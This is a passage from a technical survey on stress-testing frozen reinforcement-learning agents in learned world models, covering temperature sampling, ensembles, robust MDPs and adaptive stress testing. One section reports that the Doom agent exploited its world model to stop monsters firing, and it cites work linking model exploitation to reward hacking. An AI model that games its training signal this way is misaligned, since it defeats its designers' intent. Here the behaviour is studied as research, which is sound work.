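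The two formulas can use different values of τ. Ellefsen, Martin and Torresen (2019), in *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?*, distinguish a temperature for the weights from a temperature for the variances. *An Interactive Musical Prediction System with Mixture Density Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives a practical reason to separate them. Large predicted variances made the system's output jagged, so its designers lowered the variance temperature almost to zero. A tester could similarly set the two temperatures separately to make fireballs more frequent without making every frame noisier.

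A model with discrete latent states, like the one in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, has no variances to scale, so only the first formula applies. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) uses the same rule to choose words, dividing the scores by τ and then converting them to probabilities. The third version of Dreamer mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its probabilities, so the tester should rescale the network's own scores first and add the 1% afterwards. For example, if a variable has 32 values and the network gives one of them a probability of practically 1, the other 31 share just under 1% after the mixing. Applying τ = 2 to the mixed probabilities would raise that share to more than 35%, and the program would often pick values to which the network had given a probability of practically 0.

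Diffusion models of images and other continuous data have no list of scores to divide by a temperature, so they need a procedure designed for them. The procedure in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) only roughly matches the intended probabilities, even in a toy example.

### The Doom experiment of 2018

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of *World Models*, describes the experiment in most detail. In the game, Take Cover, monsters along the far wall of a room throw fireballs at the player, who can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

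Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a program that chose its moves at random. They used the recordings to train the image network that compresses the frames, and then the recurrent network, which samples from one of five bell curves. The recurrent network also predicts the probability that the player has just died, and the virtual game ends when this probability exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber used this fixed cutoff instead of drawing deaths at random because they found it more stable for such a rare event.

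The controller, which picks the moves, has only 1,088 weights, compared with about 6 million parameters in the two networks. It computes a weighted sum of the 64 latent numbers and the recurrent network's memory, then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. It moves left, stays or moves right depending on which third of the range the result falls in.

An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES found the weights. In each generation it ran 64 candidate controllers through 16 virtual games each and used their average survival times to choose the next candidates. All of this training took place inside the model. The controller played the real game only afterwards, with the image network compressing the frames and the recurrent network still supplying its memory.

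Ha and Schmidhuber repeated the training at five temperatures. The table shows average survival times, with the standard deviation between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature during training | Score in the real game | Score in the virtual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 193 ± 58 | 2,086 ± 140 |
| 0.50 | 196 ± 50 | 2,060 ± 277 |
| 1.00 | 868 ± 511 | 1,145 ± 690 |
| 1.15 | 1,092 ± 556 | 918 ± 546 |
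| 1.30 | 753 ± 139 | 732 ± 269 |
| Random moves | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best entry on a public leaderboard | 820 ± 58 | – |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures survived almost every virtual game to the end but did no better than random moves in the real game. The agent trained at 1.15 did best in the real game. The agent trained at 1.30 scored lower on average but was much more consistent. One standard deviation below the mean is 614 steps for this agent and 536 for the one trained at 1.15, so someone who mainly wants to avoid bad games might prefer it.

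### Why the monsters stopped shooting

At a temperature of 0.10, the virtual monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the model no longer being able to switch to the bell curve in which fireballs form. In the worked example, an event that normally has a 10% chance per step would almost certainly not happen even once at this temperature in a full game of 2,100 steps. The agent got a nearly perfect score in a game without danger and learned nothing about dodging.

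Ellefsen and colleagues later tested this explanation. They trained five models on 2,000 games of Take Cover, had each generate ten sequences of 1,000 steps, and used image processing to detect fireballs, monsters, walls and explosions. In their models, one set of five weights applies to the whole frame, so they could see which curve was dominant at each step. New fireballs came disproportionately from one curve, which supports the explanation. New monsters showed no such pattern, though monsters were also the hardest objects to detect.

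They also found that different curves modelled different rules of the game. Explosions and nearby walls, where the picture changes distinctively, each had a dominant curve. When the researchers forced one model to use a single curve throughout, the curves that didn't produce explosions generated fireballs that flew towards the player and then hovered or flew back. Besides making the monsters fire more often, raising the temperature may therefore make the program more likely to pick a curve whose rules don't fit the current situation.

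### How the agent learned to put out fireballs

In early runs, Ha and Schmidhuber's agent found ways of moving that kept the virtual monsters from firing for entire games, or that made a fireball disappear as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Such tricks were probably easy to find because the evolutionary search rewarded survival however the agent achieved it, and because the controller received the recurrent network's memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. Judging by the hovering fireballs, the agent's movements may have steered the model towards curves without explosions, but this is a guess.

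In general, an agent exploits a world model when it switches from a policy π to a policy π′ that does better in the model but worse in the reference environment:

$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi),$$

where Ĵ is the average return in the model and J the average return in the reference environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) develops a formal definition that, like this one, depends on how policies rank and not on the size of the model's errors. The paper also relates the problem to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Its proofs show how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, and that the reverse isn't always possible.

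Exploitation is hard to notice from scores inside the model. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy trained only in a learned model of a ten-hero battle game began to do badly in the real game. During this collapse, reward and deaths in the model correlated only weakly with real wins, at no more than 0.37 in absolute value. Kills and deaths in real games correlated strongly with real wins, at 0.84 and 0.82 in absolute value.

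An agent can optimise inside a learned model without exploiting it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans by improving its actions in a learned model. In a two-link pendulum swing-up task, its predicted and actual returns stayed close over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the agent planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. A full-length rollout in a world model has neither safeguard, since it can run for thousands of steps without a real observation.

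Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature to make the learned model harder to exploit. A trick that depends on precisely manipulating the model's memory becomes unreliable when the next state is noisier. If a frozen agent was trained in the same model and scores well at τ = 1 but collapses at τ = 1.3, it may have lost a trick that never worked in the real game. The collapse would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show how the agent copes with a harder version of the real task.

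### What the table does and doesn't support

The scores in the virtual column fall steadily as the temperature rises, but each row is a different controller, trained at that row's temperature. The column is therefore not a robustness curve J(π, δ) with temperature as the severity δ, because a robustness curve follows one frozen policy. The scores of 2,086 and 732, for example, come from two agents, each playing at a different temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber didn't report how the agent trained at 1.00 does at 1.30, which is what a stress test would measure.

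The table is evidence about how to train an agent, but it isn't conclusive even about that. Average scores in the real game differ by 224 steps between temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15. With 100 games at each temperature and large standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 76, so luck in the games is unlikely to explain it. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the table appears to contain only one controller per temperature.

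Wellmer and Kwok add in a footnote that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their version of the model, without the temperature adjustment, scored 849 ± 499 in the real game, close to the original 868. Ha's guide to the released code, *world models experiments* (2018), gives a training temperature of 1.25, whereas the original paper gives 1.15. It isn't clear whether this difference is related to the failed reproduction.

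Ha and Schmidhuber do make one claim that is closer to testing. They report that agents that "perform well in higher temperature settings generally perform better in the normal setting". This may describe what they observed across many runs, but the published table can't confirm it because it doesn't list any agent's scores at more than one temperature. The agent trained at the highest temperature also came only third in the real game.

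Even if the claim is true, it only covers the real game at its ordinary difficulty. An agent that does well there may still fail when the fireballs fly faster or the room is narrower. To support a claim about robustness, Ha and Schmidhuber would have needed to run the agents in a harder version of the real game, which they didn't do.

### Noise in the wrong places

A high variance temperature adds noise wherever the model's predictions are already spread out, whether or not the affected details matter to the agent. Ha and Schmidhuber mention that their image network reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in Doom. Some of the 64 latent numbers must therefore encode the bricks, and a higher temperature disturbs them along with the numbers that encode fireballs.

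A policy that fails when the bricks flicker is brittle, because a good policy should ignore them, but this test measures sensitivity to visual noise, which a tester can measure more cleanly by adding noise to the pixels of the real game. Separate temperatures for weights and variances help a little. A more direct solution is to build a control for danger instead of randomness. *RADE* (2025) does this with a learned traffic model that takes a desired level of risk as an input. Raising this level increased the share of simulated episodes with a crash from 20.6% to 50.6% on average. Other methods distort the model's predictions towards the outcomes that would be worst for the agent.

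### Events the model never learned

Temperature rescales the model's existing probabilities, so it can't produce an event the model doesn't represent. The Doom recordings came from random play, in which the agent survives about 210 steps on average. Monsters keep arriving in Take Cover and never leave, so the late, crowded part of the game must be rare in the recordings. Raising the temperature of a model trained on these recordings won't reliably recreate that part of the game.

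Raising the temperature can help when a model has learned an event but gives it too low a probability. For example, the BankHeist models that Barsainyan and colleagues tested had hardly learned the sudden moves between cities, which occur with a probability of about 0.001 per step. If a model gave such a move a probability of one in a million, τ = 2 would raise it to almost exactly 0.001. But the same setting would also raise the probability of every 10% event to 25%, so correcting one frequency would distort many others. This is acceptable when the aim is to find failures worth investigating, but the failure rate at a raised temperature isn't an estimate of the failure rate in the real game.

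Wellmer and Kwok raise a related objection: a higher temperature makes the virtual environment more uncertain but still yields only one environment. The program draws a new sample at each step, so the disturbances tend to average out over a game. An agent never has to cope with, say, a whole game in which the fireballs are 20% faster.

### Deaths that no policy could avoid

Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledge that at raised temperatures the agent may sometimes "die due to sheer misfortune, without explanation". Because the program doesn't draw deaths at random, the temperature can cause them only indirectly. A noisy draw produces a latent vector that resembles an explosion, and the network then predicts that the player is dead. The fixed cutoff prevents some unfair deaths. If the program did draw deaths at random, even a 0.1% chance of death per step would end 88% of games before they reached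 full length.

Unavoidable deaths can make a good agent look brittle. Suppose the noise gives any player a 0.1% chance of dying at each step. Even a perfect player would then survive only about 880 of the 2,100 steps on average. An agent whose score fell from 2,000 to 850 at that temperature would seem to have collapsed, although no player could do much better on average.

Enough added noise changes the task itself. Wellmer and Kwok trained controllers in learned models while randomly switching off parts of the model's network. The controllers scored 933 in the real Doom game and 625 in a car-racing game when the model had learned to work under this disturbance, but 339 and −43 when it hadn't. Random driving scores about −50. These results are also about training, but they show that noise can remove what an agent could learn from a simulated game.

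The best remedy is again to run a reference agent at the same temperature. The 2018 table provides one for a temperature of 1.30, where the controller trained at that temperature survived 732 steps in the virtual game. A frozen agent that survives 700 steps there shows little sign of brittleness. One that survives 250 may be brittle, unless the reference agent got its score by exploiting the model.

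A tester can also examine an individual death by restoring the virtual game to its saved state from ten steps earlier and trying other moves. With three possible moves per step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten moves, which is manageable for a model this small. If nearly all of them end in death, the agent was probably already doomed, and the tester should either go further back or set the case aside. If many avoid death, the agent made a mistake, at least by the rules of the model.

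### Later studies of temperature

No known study from 2025 or 2026 varies a world model's temperature while testing a fixed agent, though one may exist. Researchers have continued to vary temperature for other purposes.

*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a generative model to produce additional training data for robot-control tasks. On 30 manipulation tasks, agents trained with this data had a success rate of 63.0% at temperature 0, 69.8% at 0.4 and 59.6% at 0.8. The paper attributes the drop at 0.8 to generated transitions that don't follow the task's dynamics. As in Doom, a moderate temperature worked best, but the best value was 0.4 rather than 1.15. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), by contrast, temperature generally made no difference to the learned policies. The researchers tested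 temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in a language model that simulated how people respond to digital health coaching.

*CtRL-Sim* (2024), whose learned model controls simulated drivers, comes closer to testing because it varies the temperature when the simulation runs. Over 1,000 traffic scenes, a temperature of 1.5 gave worse results overall than 1.0. But the study measured the quality of the simulated traffic and did not stress-test a separate frozen agent.

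The missing experiment would take little work. According to *world models experiments*, the released code can run the trained Doom controller in either the real or the virtual game, and a single constant sets the temperature of the virtual game. Ha and Schmidhuber also published an interactive demonstration in which a trained car-racing agent drives inside its model while the reader adjusts the temperature, but they reported no scores from it.

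A convincing study would need several agents. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared eight frozen robot policies in a hand-built simulator and in a learned model, starting them from the same 300 situations in each. The policies ranked in the same order by success rate in both. A study of temperature would repeat this comparison at several temperatures, using a reference environment made harder in a known way, for example by speeding up the fireballs. Raising the temperature would be worthwhile only if the agents' ranking at, say, 1.3 predicted their ranking in the harder game better than their ranking at 1.0 did.

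## Using the model's uncertainty as a test

Raising the temperature makes a single model noisier. Engineers can also run the agent in several models that fit the same recordings about equally well. If the agent succeeds in some of them and fails in others, its success depends on something about the environment that the recordings don't determine. Engineers also use disagreement between models as a sign that a simulated rollout can't be trusted.

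### Several models from one set of recordings

Engineers usually estimate model uncertainty by training an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. The networks' predictions end up similar where the recordings are plentiful and differ more where they are sparse.

If member k of an ensemble of K networks predicts a next state with mean μ and variance σ², the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

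$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{outcome randomness}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

Suppose five networks each predict a ball's position with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, so the variance from outcome randomness is 9. If their means are 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51, the variance from model uncertainty is only 0.4. It rises to about 186 if the means are 30, 42, 50, 58 and 70.

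*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) uses the disagreement between ensemble members' mean predictions to estimate how far a world model is from the true dynamics. The estimate can be too low, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. For example, the false mid-air jump in the Counter-Strike model would probably appear in every member of an ensemble.

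Dropout is a way to get many models with less computation. During each prediction, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units. Each selection, called a mask, produces a slightly different network. In *Monte-Carlo dropout*, the program makes predictions with many masks, averages the predictions, and uses their spread to estimate model uncertainty.

### Dropout masks as environments

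Dropout's Dream Land, a method Wellmer and Kwok introduced in 2021, treats each dropout mask as a separate environment instead of averaging over the masks. The idea comes from domain randomisation, in which engineers train an agent in a simulator while varying settings such as friction. A learned model has no friction setting, so the method varies the masks instead. While the agent trains in the model, the program switches off each unit with a probability of 10%. It never masks the agent's action, because zero could itself be a valid action, such as a move to the left.

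In the car-racing game, controllers trained in these changing environments scored 625 in the real game. Controllers trained in an ordinary world model scored 399, and those trained on the average of ten dropout masks scored −56, about the same as random driving. The changing environments produced better controllers even though training with dropout had raised the model's prediction loss on unseen recordings from 3.10 to 3.57. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that the variety improved the controllers, because a trick that exploits one environment's errors is unlikely to work in all of them.

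Their method draws a new mask at every step, so its disturbances tend to average out over a game, as they do with temperature. When they kept one mask for a whole game instead, the controllers scored lower in the real games, with 601 instead of 625 in car racing and 786 instead of 933 in Doom. A fixed mask is probably still better for testing, because the environment follows one set of rules throughout and the tester can reproduce a failure by reusing the same mask and random draws.

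Wellmer and Kwok also tried an ensemble of two separately trained car-racing models. Switching between them from one game to the next gave no benefit (a score of 398), and switching at every step gave a score of −78, worse than random driving. They point out that the controller reads the model's internal memory, which two separately trained networks encode differently.

A frozen agent could fail in another ensemble member for the same reason, without being brittle. The Doom controller and the Dreamer agents both take a model's memory as input. The remedy is to let such an agent keep using its own network for memory, as it does in the real game, and to use the other model only to generate observations.

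### Testing one agent across the models

A test of one frozen agent would go like this:

1. Train perhaps ten models on the same recordings, or choose ten dropout masks. Check each on recordings it hasn't seen, and discard any that predict clearly worse than the rest.
2. Choose a set of real starting observations and use the same set in every model.
3. Run the agent many times in each model, keeping the model or mask fixed for the whole rollout.
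4. Calculate the agent's average return in each model, and compare the averages.
5. Run a reference agent in the same models.

Suppose a Pong agent plays 100 games in each of ten models and its average scores are 17, 17, 16, 16, 16, 15, 15, 14, 6 and 2. The overall mean is 13.4, and the CVaR over the worst 20% of models is 4. If scores within a model have a standard deviation of 5, each average has a standard error of 0.5, so luck doesn't explain the two low scores.

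If a reference agent scores 16 in both of those models, the first agent is sensitive to some difference between them. If the reference agent also scores around 4, the models may have made the game unplayable. Watching the games would help, because the recordings are consistent with a ball that leaves the paddle a little faster but not with one that vanishes.

CVaR is worth calculating separately across models and across games, because pooling all 1,000 games and averaging the worst 200 mixes unlucky games in harmless models with ordinary games in harmful ones. Failing in two of ten models also doesn't mean the agent has a 20% chance of failing in the real game, because the ten networks are not a random sample of all the models the recordings allow.

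### The worst model within a limit

An ensemble only contains the models that training happened to produce. A *robust Markov decision process*, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui described in 2005, covers every model within some distance of a central one. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) gives a common version. For each state and action, it allows any distribution q whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the central model's prediction p is at most a limit ε:

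$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{s'} q(s') \log \frac{q(s')}{p(s')} \le \epsilon$$

The divergence is zero when q and p are the same, and grows as q moves probability to outcomes that p treats as unlikely. To evaluate a frozen policy, we calculate its value under the worst allowed distribution at every step:

$$V(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q:\, D_{KL}(q\|p) \le \epsilon} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V(s'), \qquad a = \pi(s)$$

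The minimum has a simple solution. Let λ be a price for each unit of divergence, and minimise the expected value plus that price. Setting the derivative for each q(s′) to zero gives

$$V(s') + \lambda\left(\log \frac{q(s')}{p(s')} + 1\right) + \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q(s') \propto p(s')\, e^{-V(s')/\lambda},$$

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A looser limit ε corresponds to a smaller λ and therefore a stronger distortion.

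In this example, the three possible next states have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and values of 10, 5 and 0, and λ = 2. The unscaled weights are 0.90 · e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0061, 0.09 · e⁻²·⁵ ≈ 0.0074 and 0.01 · 1 = 0.0100. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the last column of the table.

| Next state | Value | Model's probability | At temperature 2 | Worst case, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 0.900 | 0.703 | 0.259 |
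| Middling | 5 | 0.090 | 0.222 | 0.315 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.426 |
| **Expected value** | | **9.45** | **8.15** | **4.16** |

Temperature reweights outcomes only by how likely they are, whereas the exponential distortion also accounts for how bad they are for the agent. However, most of the gap between 8.15 and 4.16 arises because the distortion changes the distribution more. Its divergence from the original is 1.67, compared with 0.18 at temperature 2. When λ is about 4.4, the distortion's divergence is also 0.18, and the expected value is again about 8.15. The two methods agree here because the less likely outcomes are also the worse ones.

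Raising the temperature and applying the distortion have opposite effects when the most likely outcome is bad. Suppose the values are 0, 5 and 10 instead, with the most likely state now the worst. The expected value is then 0.55. Temperature 2 raises it to 1.85, which makes the environment easier, while the distortion with λ = 2 lowers it to 0.04. In a Doom room where the monsters nearly always fire, a higher temperature would make them fire less often.

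The credibility of a distorted model depends on the data. In the last column of the table, the chance of a good outcome is 26%. If that were the true probability, only about one in 25,000 sets of ten attempts would have at least nine good outcomes, so recording nine good outcomes in ten attempts would practically rule this model out. A tester should tighten the limit as recordings accumulate, and could reasonably use a looser one for rarely recorded situations.

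The calculation needs V, the return the frozen agent can expect from each next state. One way to apply it to a large world model is to draw 50 candidate next states, estimate V for each with short rollouts or a separate network, and pick one with probability proportional to exp(−V/λ). Always choosing the worst candidate is a much harsher test. Kim and Sreenath (2026) show in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that choosing the worst of m samples has a divergence of log m, or about 3.9 for 50.

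Kim and Sreenath apply the same formula to whole models, giving more weight to an ensemble member if the agent does badly in it. For the ten Pong averages above, a λ of 5 would lower the weighted mean from 13.4 to 6.5. Weighting whole models also keeps the rules constant during a rollout.

### CVaR as a worst case

If the limit on an adversary applies separately at each step, the adversary can make bad outcomes more likely at every step. In the example, this raises the chance of at least one bad outcome in ten steps from 9.6% to 99.6%. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) describe such step-by-step worst cases as very conservative and study a limit on the whole path instead. The adversary may multiply the transition probabilities, but the product of the factors along any path can't exceed 1/α. They prove that the agent's expected result under the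 worst such changes equals its CVaR over the worst fraction α of cases.

For the worst 10% of cases, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 10. In the three-state example, it can raise the probability of the bad outcome from 0.01 to 0.10 and that of the middling one from 0.09 to 0.90, which leaves the good one with a probability of zero. The expected value is then 4.5, which is also the average of the worst 10% of the original outcomes. In a multi-step problem, the adversary may use its whole allowance in a single step. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an example in which a transition with a probability of 0.1 becomes certain.

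A tester can therefore calculate one kind of worst case from ordinary rollouts. Averaging the worst 100 of 1,000 rollouts estimates how the agent would do in the most harmful environment that makes no path more than ten times as likely as the model does. The tester doesn't need a distorted model or an estimate of V. However, this method can only reweight events that the model already generates. The KL method has the same limitation, because q is zero wherever p is zero.

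### Evidence from robust training

Most experiments with these methods use uncertainty to train better agents. They can show that training in uncertain or adverse models is useful, but not that testing a trained agent in such models reveals its weaknesses.

Rigter and colleagues developed WAKER, a method for choosing where to collect data for a world model. An exploring agent visits many versions of a simulated environment, and WAKER favours the versions in which an ensemble disagrees most. In Clean Up, for example, the versions differ in the size of the area and the number and colours of the blocks the agent has to push. Afterwards, they trained agents for specific tasks inside the world model and tested them in 100 randomly chosen versions of the actual environment. The table shows the average over the worst ten versions, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

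| Task | WAKER | Versions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: sort blocks | 0.711 ± 0.09 | 0.397 ± 0.12 |
| Car Clean Up: sort blocks | 0.894 ± 0.04 | 0.665 ± 0.14 |
| Terrain Walker: walk | 818 ± 15 | 749 ± 40 |
| Terrain Walker: flip | 955 ± 12 | 936 ± 10 |
| Terrain Hopper: hop | 342 ± 35 | 279 ± 43 |
| Terrain Hopper: stand | 640 ± 68 | 662 ± 52 |

The gains were largest in the block-sorting tasks and depended on good exploration. When the exploring agent moved at random, both methods scored close to zero at sorting blocks in Clean Up. WAKER also reduced the world model's prediction error on the worst 10% of trajectories, which suggests that the disagreement corresponded to real errors.

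Kim and Sreenath trained agents against adverse outcomes and an adversely weighted ensemble of physics simulators with different settings, not learned models. In one experiment, a drone carried a payload on a cable. When the payload was heavier, the cable longer and the disturbances stronger than in training, a standard agent crashed in 40% of episodes and theirs in none. They report that these rates come from 20 episodes, but two other methods in the comparison have rates of 12% and 16%, which are impossible with 20 episodes.

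Both studies test their finished agents in hand-built environments with explicit changes. They use a learned model's uncertainty, if at all, only during training.

Other researchers change the world model itself to work against the agent during *offline learning*, where the agent learns only from existing recordings and so can't discover the model's errors by acting in the real environment. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the policy to raise its return while updating the world model to lower it. The resulting agents did better than those from a range of existing methods on 12 simulated robot tasks with added noise and three tasks controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

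Adversarial training can also make a model's environment too difficult. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* reports that small changes to the settings of RAMBO, an earlier adversarial method, could make it severely underestimate the value of actions and destabilize its model updates. A tester who trained a model against a frozen agent might have the same problem and mistake an impossible environment for a weakness in the agent. *Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* aims for training environments that are "difficult but solvable", and stress tests need the same kind of environment.

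### When high uncertainty disqualifies a rollout

Researchers who evaluate robots in video models often use uncertainty in the opposite way, to decide when to stop believing the model. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, built a video model that can work in both directions: it predicts frames from a robot's actions, and it infers the actions from frames. During a rollout, the program compares the actions a that the policy commanded with the actions â that the model infers from its own generated frames:

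$$U = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \lVert a_i - \hat a_i \rVert$$

It does this for every block of l = 16 actions, or 1.6 seconds. If U exceeds a threshold, the generated robot is no longer following the policy's actions, and the program ends the rollout.

Tseng and colleagues trained the model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. They then ran seven frozen policies in the model and on the real robot, starting each policy from the same 36 or 37 situations in both. Four policies performed the familiar task. The other three performed a version missing from the training data, in which the destinations for utensils and rubbish were swapped. People who didn't know which videos were real scored whether the robot chose the right object, lifted it and placed it correctly. The table shows how closely the success rates in the model correlated with the real ones.

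| Threshold for U | Rollouts stopped | Correlation, familiar task | Correlation, reversed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.956 | 0.853 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.974 | 0.881 |
| 0.02 | 4.9% | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 0.01 | 10.2% | 0.941 | 0.902 |

Across both tasks, stopping rollouts at a threshold of 0.02 raised the correlation from 0.871 to 0.929. The strictest threshold lowered the correlation on the familiar task, probably because the program stopped rollouts that would have ended in success and the scorers then counted them as failures. The separate columns use only 12 and 9 data points, so small differences between thresholds mean little.

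A model can also match the real success rate but get individual rollouts wrong. When Tseng and colleagues sorted rollouts by whether and how the robot failed, the model reproduced the real result 56% of the time, averaged across the categories. The best of three other models reached 45%.

The check is useful for stress tests because an unpredictable scene shouldn't raise U by itself. A person may or may not bump the table, for example, and either event is consistent with the robot's commanded movements. But the check probably misses some errors in how objects behave. If the generated arm moves exactly as commanded while a cup sticks to an open gripper, U may stay low.

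*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a network to a video model. For each small part of a frame, this network estimates the probability that the prediction is accurate to within a chosen error. The estimates should be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the parts given a confidence of 70% are accurate. In one version, the training penalty is the squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the part is accurate and 0 if not. If a part is accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 for a confidence of 1, so training discourages overconfidence.

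On unseen recordings from the same robot dataset, the confidence values were well calibrated. For example, they fell where the video model wrongly generated a green object inside the robot's gripper. But confidence was only weakly correlated with error (−0.37 for one version of the network and −0.17 for another). A tester could therefore use low confidence to decide which rollouts to inspect, but not to reject rollouts automatically.

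Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real trajectories under unfamiliar conditions, ten each for new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and changes to the gripper's appearance. They report that the confidence maps still marked the unreliable areas. But their theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for conditions like those in the training data, so it doesn't cover stress tests, in which testers deliberately go beyond those conditions.

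### Hard tests in unfamiliar territory

The hardest conditions are often the ones where the model is most uncertain. When WAKER searched for disagreement, it favoured larger areas with more blocks and steeper terrain. As Wellmer and Kwok raised the dropout rate, the model's predictions got steadily worse, but agents trained in it did better in the real games, up to a rate somewhere between 10% and 20%. They suspect that higher rates began to change the task itself.

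Discarding every uncertain rollout would make the test too easy. A robot that fails only at cluttered tables could pass if the model's predictions for those tables are uncertain. Keeping every rollout would count the model's errors as failures of the agent. The exponential distortion makes this problem worse because it favours next states with low values, even when those values come from model errors.

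Whether an uncertainty signal is a good reason to stop or discard a rollout depends on what kind of uncertainty it measures. The confidence score from Mei and colleagues compares a prediction with what happened, so it should be low for a truly random outcome even if the model is perfect. A rule that removes low-confidence rollouts could therefore discard one in which a pedestrian steps into the road, which is the case a tester most wants to see. A mismatch between commanded and generated actions is a better reason to stop, because it shows that the rollout no longer tests the policy's decisions. Disagreement between ensemble members falls between these two, because it may reflect real gaps in the data, but every member's prediction could still be possible.

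Stopped rollouts should count as undecided, not as failures. If 60 of 100 rollouts succeed, 25 fail and the program stops 15, the failure rate for all 100 would have been between 25% and 40%, assuming the model is right about the other 85. This range usually widens as conditions get harder. Once it runs from, say, 10% to 80%, the test can no longer distinguish a robust agent from a brittle one.

The most direct way to narrow the range is to collect real data where the agent fails and the models' predictions differ. Engineers can run a few real trials under those conditions, retrain the models and repeat the test. If the retrained models all predict success, the earlier failure probably came from model error. If they all predict failure and the agent also fails in the real trials, the evidence that it is brittle is much stronger. Engineers can run such trials with a cluttered table, but they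 can't safely stage them with a pedestrian in the road, so they have to rely on existing recordings of near misses, which are rare.

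## Searching for likely failures instead of waiting for them

A world model that has learned how often things happen will seldom generate rare accidents. If a frozen agent fails in one rollout in 1,000, a tester who runs ordinary rollouts will mostly see successes. The tester can instead choose the model's random draws to cause a failure. The difficulty is choosing draws that would be plausible in an ordinary rollout.

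### The cost of waiting

If each rollout fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N rollouts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If a failure has probability p = 0.001 per rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after about 3,000 rollouts, or roughly 3/p. At three minutes per rollout, that takes a little over six days. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% requires around 100 failures, which would take about 100,000 rollouts, or 208 days. Running rollouts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

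After 3,000 rollouts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A robot that repeats its task 200 times a day could still fail about once every five days.

Mature safety systems rarely fail. In one large set of simulated encounters, ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend, let two aircraft come dangerously close in about 1.7 of every 10,000. A tester would need to simulate about 17,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find these cases sooner and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X.

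### The most probable path to a failure

In adaptive stress testing, a program searches for ways to make the system under test fail. At each step, the program chooses the disturbance x, which covers everything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's next move. The system under test does not change during the search.

Finding just any failure is too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

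$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where E is the set of failure states and p(x | s) is the probability, or for continuous disturbances the density, of disturbance x in state s.

The search program is itself a reinforcement learning agent, with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

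Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the last line rewards probable paths. The miss distance d measures how close the episode came to a failure, for example how far apart the aircraft were at their nearest point. Without d, the program would get no guidance until it found its first failure. The failure reward R_E has to be large enough that an improbable path ending in failure scores higher than a probable path that ends safely.

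The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program whose internal state Lee and colleagues couldn't read, so they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment by replaying them and then try a different continuation. It chooses seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the branches that have scored well.

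The same procedure could run inside many learned world models. In a model with discrete latent states, the disturbance would be the sampled state, and the network already outputs its probability.

### Near collisions between aircraft

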